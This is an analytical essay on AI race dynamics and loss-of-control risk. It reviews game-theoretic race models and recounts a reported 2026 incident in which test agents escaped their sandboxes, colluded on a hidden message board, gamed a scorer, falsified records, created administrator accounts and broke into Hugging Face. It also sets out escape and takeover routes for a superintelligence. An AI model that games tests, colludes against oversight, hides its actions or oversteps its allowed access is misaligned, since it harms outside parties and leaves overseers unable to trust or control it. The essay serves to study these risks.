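If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year and safety improves at the same rate as before, humanity should launch when the risk from AI is about 1%. If those other dangers were ten times as great, the limit would be about 9%. Bostrom's model gave 19% because it counts ordinary deaths, and in his example 2.5% of people die each year, while the risk to humanity as a whole is very small. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also worried that selfish people who wanted to save their own lives would accept even more.

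The argument from exposure is therefore valid, but its strength depends on how likely the other catastrophes are and on whether AI would prevent them. AI also creates some of the danger. Fearon thinks its worst effects on security may come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Bostrom also warns that systems short of AGI could spread such weapons, and that a pause at that stage would leave people living with the danger for longer. More capable AI might help both defenders and attackers, and nobody knows which it would help more.

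The strongest argument for calling a shortfall existential is probably that attackers could use AI sooner than defenders. A person with a stolen model might need only a laboratory to make a new disease. Defenders with an equally good model might design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. The same organisational delays that keep AI from raising profits could then lead to millions of deaths. Even so, a pandemic from which humanity recovered would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

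## A mathematical model of a race between AI developers

Bostrom and Binder ask when humanity should launch a superintelligence, as if one decision-maker chose the date. In a race, each developer chooses its own date, knowing that a rival may launch first. Any of them can gain time by cutting back on safety work, so the fear of losing can make a loss of control more likely. The size of this effect depends on how close the race is and how much the developers dread each other's success.

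### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. That team's s is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

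A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options:

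- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- **Overtake.** The follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth about s − D.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, or equivalently, s is at most D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it picks s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

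With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If it picked 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The follower would prefer to do so, because its payoff would be about 0.3 if it won and 0.25 if it lost. The leader's payoff would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.15. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, D/e is 1, so the leader can take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

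The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The leader stays at a safety level of 0.4 only if the follower is right behind it, at 0.2. Otherwise the leader could slow down and still win. Neither team wants a disaster, and the leader would take every precaution if it were alone.

In this model, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a longer American lead would leave more room for safety, other things being equal. But if the effort to double the lead also doubled the enmity, the risk would stay the same.

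### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random, with all values between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to three examples.

| Example | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
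|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is always lowest when the teams know nothing, even about themselves. A team that knows nothing has little to gain from a small cut in safety, which probably won't decide the race but makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. A team that knows a rival is just ahead or just behind can see that a small cut will decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers who can now test their rivals' published models know considerably more.

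This need not contradict the history of the German bomb, where better intelligence would have calmed the Allies, because the model assumes that every team is racing, and Germany was not. Even in the model, a leader that learns its lead is at least e becomes perfectly safe. Information does harm on average, over all the leads that chance might produce.

Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for carelessness.

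*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, a draft thesis) models the same kind of race in an economy where using more AI makes people richer but adds to the risk of extinction. In one example, the loser consumes 70% as much as the winner. If the leader is far enough ahead, it can use the amount of AI that a planner acting for everybody would choose and still win. With half that lead, humanity's chance of survival falls from about 67% to 25%.

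Even the planner in this example accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for making people 55 times richer. Few people would call that prudent, so the percentages deserve little weight. The thesis is more useful on how badly a loser might fare. Currie notes that Japan's income per head had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat, so enmity may be lower than it feels during a contest. But the United States wanted Japan as an ally, and the owner of a superintelligence might not need allies.

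### An illustrative game between two states

People often defend racing by saying that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this reasoning has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. The essay disputes that the AI race has this structure.

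A small example with invented numbers can help to settle when it is. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state's payoff is

(1 − d)(q + (1 − q)r),

where d is the chance of disaster, q is the state's chance of winning and r is the value it puts on its rival's win. Its own win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so r is the same as 1 − e in the earlier model. The chance of disaster is 5% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. Each state has an even chance of winning, unless one races alone, in which case it wins 95% of the time.

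| What the two states do | Payoff if r = 0.4 | Payoff if r = 0.8 | Payoff if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.665 | 0.855 | 0.903 |
| This state races alone | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| This state holds back alone | 0.387 | 0.729 | 0.815 |
| Both race | 0.560 | 0.720 | 0.760 |

For instance, a state that races alone when r is 0.4 gets 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 0.873.

At r = 0.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (0.873 against 0.665) or races (0.56 against 0.387). Both states therefore race and get 0.56 each, although each would get 0.665 if both held back. At r = 0.9, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty to stop it from racing.

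With these numbers, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when r passes about 0.78, and above about 0.88 a state should hold back whatever its rival does. Between those values, the states are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At r = 0.8, for example, a state should race if its rival holds back and hold back if its rival races. Nobody can measure the value of a rival's victory precisely enough to know that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

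The value of r depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a government considers the drop from a Chinese victory to extinction ten times as large as the drop from an American victory to a Chinese one. Its r is then 10/11, or about 0.91. Arthur Compton, who preferred Nazi rule to extinction, would presumably have put r even higher. A government can therefore leave the prisoner's dilemma by coming to see extinction as worse, even if its opinion of its rival doesn't change.

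Holding back helps even if only one side does it. If one state has an r of 0.9 and the other an r of 0.4, the first holds back and the second races, and the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 20%. The cautious state will probably lose the race, but by its own standards it does better than if it had also raced.

### Does a second racer make things worse?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a similar game in which caution by one side achieves nothing. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the dangers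 of hurried development.

Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and costs it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.05, the gain is 3.6. A cost of 3 would not prevent a race. With a cost of 4, the countries could avoid one, because neither would want to be the first to accelerate.

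But the countries might still accelerate if c were 4. If one accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does, so the other would only lower its own chance of winning by keeping to the normal pace. Both accelerating is therefore an equilibrium however large c is. When c is large enough, both keeping to the normal pace is also an equilibrium, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman, who think the race to superintelligence has this form, call it a trust dilemma.

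Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one. In the illustrative game, if the chance of disaster were 20% as soon as one state raced, then at r = 0.8 a state that raced alone would get 0.792 and one that held back alone would get 0.648. Mutual restraint would give each state 0.855 and a mutual race 0.72, so chicken would become a coordination game. Whether a careful country should hold back alone therefore depends partly on whether a second racer adds to the danger. One escaped superintelligence may be enough to ruin everybody, which favours RAND's assumption. But a leader with a close rival has less time for precautions, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which favours restraint by the follower.

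RAND's report also considers a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and the race ends. The countries can then punish cheating: if one accelerates, the other does so too for the rest of the race. This threat can keep both at the normal pace if AGI is likely to be far off and if both earn more in the meantime at that pace than they would if both accelerated. When AGI seems close, little time remains for punishment, and a single acceleration may decide the race. A promise of restraint could therefore hold for years and then fail near the end, when it is most needed.

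*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In all of this work, danger helps restrain the players, provided they trust each other enough.

### The suicide region

Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on whether anyone races. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for general readers. It says that nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might if the alternative were certain defeat.

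The mathematics is short. Two players are about to be able to deploy AGI, which costs I and is worth V if it works. It works with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, then:

- **the leader** gets πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- **the follower** gets −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π. But deploying AGI is worth the risk in itself only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

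Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each player, and the chance of success is 50%. A player will deploy once the prize is worth 2, although the gamble is only worthwhile once the prize reaches 102. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the gamble would only be worthwhile from 1,002, but the player would still deploy at 2. In the original example, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize of 202.

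Developers who consider themselves unusually responsible have an additional reason to hurry. If a developer thinks it has a 60% chance of success and its rival only 50%, going first spares it an expected loss of 10 in the original example. This is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everybody, would slow the race, because a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals might respond by speeding up.

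The cancellation in Tan's model depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys AGI at once, so waiting does not avoid AGI. Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, where the opponent's acceleration is the default. Abraham and colleagues get the same cancellation when the rival accelerates, but not when the rival keeps to the normal pace. Tan's result is therefore best read as a warning about the last stage of a race, when each side is sure that the other is about to launch, and it does not establish that danger has no influence before then.

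Tan draws two remedies from the algebra. The first is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys, and so does not cancel out. Developers would post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as the planner, the penalty would have to be twice D. Tan concedes that nobody could post a sum on the scale of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller one would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive 49.5% of it, which would leave the winner barely ahead.

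### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy required stronger safeguards at each new level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

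Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This closely resembles the leader's rule in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a developer can take every precaution only if it is far enough ahead.

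The change fits the race models but is weak evidence for them, because the explanation came from Anthropic, and a company that wants to keep selling better AI systems has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version as replacing hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He thought it more honest to break the promise openly than to break it silently later.

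Six months later, both leading American developers paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent evaded its controls, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

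These pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of Tan's model. The companies were competing closely and had no agreement that obliged their rivals to stop, but a warning shot still led them to pause, at least for a while.

The pauses also set the developers back much less than giving up the race would have. A developer that is months ahead or behind can lose two weeks without deciding the race, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra only days after it lifted its hold on the large training run. A company whose AI breaks into another firm's computers may also face lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers that its competitors do not. Tan wants the law to create private losses of this kind, which give a developer a selfish reason to stop. Nobody yet knows whether such losses would matter to a developer that believed it was weeks away from a decisive advantage.

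Anthropic's conduct suggests that promising to pause is different from pausing. A company that promises to pause must stop at a moment it cannot foresee, perhaps just when a rival is catching up. It can instead choose a short pause at a time when it would lose little by stopping. In September, Amodei and Altman called for the whole industry to slow down, which also makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would gladly stop if the others did.

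### What the models leave out

Each of these models has a finishing line, and most of the rewards go to whoever crosses it first. If Fearon and Ding are right that nuclear deterrents will survive and that the use of AI matters more than its invention, coming second is less terrible, and the pressure to cut corners is weaker. Abraham and colleagues mention that a country might even gain by coming second, because it could learn from the leader's work. In the models, an AI that works also delivers its full value immediately, so they cannot represent the shortfall argument.

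The model includes safety only as a delay. But as Abraham and colleagues point out, a careless developer may cause an accident that turns the public against it, and may then finish later than a careful one. Customers may also pay more for a system they can trust.

Both players in the RAND game agree on how large the dangers are, but real governments do not. In the illustrative game, a state that sees no danger of disaster will race for any value of r below 1, however mild it expects its rival's rule to be. An argument about whether a superintelligence could escape may therefore slow a race more than an argument about the rival's intentions.

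In these models, each country is also a single player that bears the consequences of its own choices. In reality, company executives and officials decide, and everybody else shares the risk. The executives may value winning far more than the public does, which amounts to a lower r. Governments can also change the game by regulating companies, and rivals can change it by attacking a data centre instead of building a better one.

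In these models, a disaster can happen only once, when the winner deploys its AI, but the incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training, before any developer had won the race.

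## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the argument from loss of control

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had told them to do it. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Until then, the argument from loss of control had rested mostly on theory and small experiments. The agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI stopped them, so the incident is much more relevant to some steps of the argument than to others.

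### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent must use one named flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

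About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These estimates come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days.

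The behaviour began two months earlier, during training. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in a shared system, asking other agents for a file it needs. |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, partly with the help of such notes. |
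| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared system, and OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds login credentials of Hugging Face users on the open internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
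| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alarm and connects its own tests to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement. |

Most of the agents had no part in this. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them, and about 1,200 used the message board. Those 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They divided up the work, followed coordinators and sometimes vetoed each other's plans. During the break-in, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

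### What the agents were after

METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

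METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, and that this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found an answer, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. Instead, they attacked another company for information that could not have improved their scores.

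Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the control argument, according to which AI will do harm as a by-product of pursuing something else. However, many of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some agents refused. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

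METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and METR could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important was removed without a note saying so. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

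### How OpenAI found and stopped them

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were messaging each other and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to the test but advised that the test did not have to stop. When the shared system crashed in July, the staff leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

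On 17 July, after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI staff investigated an alarm about unusual activity and traced it to ExploitGym. By then, the agents had gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

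OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It later paused training of its newest models.

OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. They were not running on these tests. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result probably looks better than it would have at the time.

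Anthropic, Meta and Google have made disclosures similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

### The control argument from training to takeover

The short version of the control argument is that it is possible to build an AI system that humans cannot control. A fuller version includes an account of how developers could do so without meaning to.

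1. Training rewards what a system does and leaves its goals unknown.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and usually by staying in operation.
3. A superintelligence could act on this and succeed.
4. People might then be unable to correct it.

Conclusion: developers could permanently lose control of a system whose goals they did not choose.

### Rewarded behaviour and unknown goals

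In reinforcement learning, software scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found two clear examples of agents being rewarded for cheating or getting around restrictions. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website that had no setting for this, so it took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time that way. Cheating and attempts to get around restrictions both became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

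The agents also learned to cooperate when they were not supposed to. OpenAI trains its models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to unofficial channels. Training again sometimes rewarded the result.

This is strong evidence that training can produce behaviour that developers neither want nor notice, but weaker evidence about the goals a model has learned. The research model might have learned to seek high scores, to finish every task by any means, or to go along with whatever other agents were doing. In one case, an agent decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. That looks more like misplaced obedience than a secret plan. A superintelligence that obeyed the wrong instructions would be dangerous in a different way from one with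 its own plan, and OpenAI could not have used its scores to distinguish them.

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their circumstances. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging because it suggests that fairly simple measures can prevent much of the bad behaviour, but it also means that a model's good conduct in one setting is poor evidence of how it will act in another. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

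Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out the right values for itself. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same values, and a system could recognise what is right without acting on it. The agents that called the attack unethical and then joined it are a small example of the second problem.

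### Power and survival as means

The Hugging Face agents had the ordinary aim of passing a test. In pursuing it, some began to collect passwords, information and access to computers that might be useful to the group, even when these didn't help with their own tasks. METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as having a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behavior.

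The agents sought limited power. They wanted access to computers that might help with the test, over a period of days. They also turned down some kinds of power that were available, although they continued with the attack. One agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but held back because of the ethical risks. The group considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when one agent objected that this would be manipulation.

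The evidence on survival is more surprising, because several agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent, which had plenty of time left, called the sacrifice "rational" because it thought its own score was already lost and the information would help the others.

The incident counts against the idea that any capable AI will cling to its own existence. It does not refute the claim that AI systems will tend to protect themselves. According to the argument, survival is only a means to a goal, so an agent should give it up when that serves the goal better.

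It also suggests that the survival of a single agent may be the wrong focus, because switching off one agent will not stop a project that any copy of that agent can continue. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and more time, which then coordinated hundreds of others.

Rendall and colleagues add that people may deliberately build systems that seek power. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, and governments that compete for international influence are likely to pay for the most powerful systems. A government that did not seek power through AI might lose influence to one that did. So humanity could face a problem with power-seeking AI even if every system did what its owner intended.

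### What a superintelligence could do

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a superintelligence might escape control. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. They cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined a system sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, with a promise to help them dominate the world. They compare people trying to control a superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

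The incident makes some of the argument from loss of control easier to believe. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and got through the defences of two technology companies. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A system that can run many copies of itself may therefore be able to do much more than tests of a single copy suggest.

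But the agents were also clumsy. They overwrote each other's work, set off false alarms and sometimes acted on messages without checking who had sent them. At one point, several confidently predicted when their computers would next restart, and were wrong. The main purpose of their work was to find a general way to fool the scorer, and they never found one during the period METR studied. They also had some luck, because Hugging Face users had left working credentials where anyone could find them.

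The incident shows that groups of present-day agents can get past some real defences. Taking power from governments and armies would be much harder, and the agents did not attempt anything like it. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than these agents, but the incident cannot show how capable it would be or whether developers can build one.

### Whether people could still correct it

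Many people assume that developers can turn off an AI system if it misbehaves. OpenAI did this once its staff understood what was happening, stopping the tests within about a day and the research model within a week.

The difficulty was noticing what the agents were doing. The first repair, in early July, failed because the people responsible did not understand this, and the second worked because they did. A system could therefore remain out of control for some time without being able to resist a shutdown, as long as it did not attract attention.

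The agents sometimes tried to conceal what they were doing. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified to make it look as if they were doing something else. All the cases METR found were small tests, and it warns that more extensive tampering might have been harder to detect. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They generally wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, which is why OpenAI's monitors can catch this behaviour. Such monitors would be much less useful against a system that also concealed its reasoning.

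Agents trying to hide from people might do the most damage inside the company that made them. If they could keep running unnoticed and interfere with the company's monitoring, they might influence how it trained its next models. Each new model would be harder to trust and better at hiding. This is speculation, since the agents in July had much narrower aims. But developers could lose control gradually in this way, without a dramatic escape.

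Rendall and colleagues think that the last chance to stop a misaligned system would come before it became superintelligent. They also think people and AI could face a security dilemma. People might fear that a system was about to gain an advantage over them, while the system expected them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate. The Hugging Face agents do not fit this description because they were not trying to stop people from shutting them down.

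### Can anyone reason about superintelligence?

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, also questions whether people can say anything useful about superintelligence. He asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that by hypothesis we cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues interpret this as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, killed people before modern medicine made it possible to describe them.

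That is a good reply to anyone who treats Fearon's question as evidence of safety. But Fearon is right that ignorance also limits what believers in the risk can claim. Nobody can be sure that a superintelligence would defeat every precaution if nobody can describe what it would do. It makes sense to be uncertain in both directions, and to give more weight to the parts of the argument that people can test on existing systems.

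### Would intelligence grow fast enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen. Rendall and colleagues say his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) may be among the strongest on that side of the debate. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow very fast for a long time, and that several things would slow this growth. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Computer hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Large improvements in hardware and software may also bring much smaller improvements in intelligence.

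He also stresses that one slow part of a process can limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time thinking and writing code, and 20% waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the experiments would take as long as before, so research would go only five times faster.

Rendall and colleagues reply that AI agents are already crucial to building new AI systems, so the early stages of an intelligence explosion may have begun. The agents' role shows that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not that each improvement will lead to a larger one.

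Thorstad's objection is also less damaging to the control argument than it first appears, because superintelligence would be dangerous even if it took decades to arrive. A slower arrival would give developers more time to find out what their systems had learned and to correct mistakes, so his objection weakens the claim that correction would be impossible more than the claim that superintelligence could overpower people. But developers might not use the extra time well, especially if competition gave them a reason to cut back on safety.

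### Would AI want power?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals who competed for status. They argued that machines did not evolve that way, so they would have no reason to want power over anyone unless people built them to want it.

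This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will hate or envy people, but it does not answer the argument about useful means, which does not depend on AI having a desire to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evolutionary past, and nobody trained them to want power over other companies. They broke in because they thought it would help with a test. Nor does the argument depend on AI being conscious, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, training can give a system complex strategic behaviour whether or not it experiences anything.

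LeCun could fairly answer that the incident resulted from a particular way of training AI, which rewards success with too little regard for how the system achieves it. OpenAI has drawn much the same conclusion. It now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. If this training works on much more capable systems, it would undermine the claim that developers are likely to build a power-seeking superintelligence by accident, though someone could still build one deliberately.

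### Would humans lose power?

If AI systems gain power, humans do not necessarily lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. The question is useful because power is not always a fixed quantity that one side gains at the other's expense. Doctors and engineers have great power over other people's lives without ruling them, and an AI system might have great influence while people kept the final say.

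For a takeover to follow, AI systems would need enough power to override people's decisions, goals that conflicted with human ones, and a way to stop people from taking the power back. The agents at Hugging Face briefly gained unauthorised power, but the company cut off their access on 13 July. On this view, the incident fell far short of human disempowerment.

The main reply is that people could permanently lose power without any single decisive event. If they relied on AI to run their companies and armed forces, they might keep the legal right to give orders but lose the ability to enforce them. But this depends on people first handing over a great deal of control, which they could still choose not to do.

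### What developers and experts estimate

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that loss of control is already possible with current models, though it did not mean a permanent takeover. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer that fails to keep a model to its task may still be able to turn it off, so the decision to shelve the model is better evidence of a continuing alignment problem than of an approaching catastrophe.

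In the same month, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its Claude Opus 5.5 model as "low". This need not contradict OpenAI's caution, since the companies were judging different models. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and a low risk from one current model is weak evidence about the risk from a future superintelligence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. In the Hugging Face incident five months later, AI systems cooperated and persisted more than many people expected, but this does not overturn the judgement that current systems cannot take over.

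In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, estimates of the risk depended on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

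These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The respondents were also experts in building AI, not in forecasting, and probably few of them had a method for calculating either number. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not that the risk is closer to 5% than to 1% or 20%.

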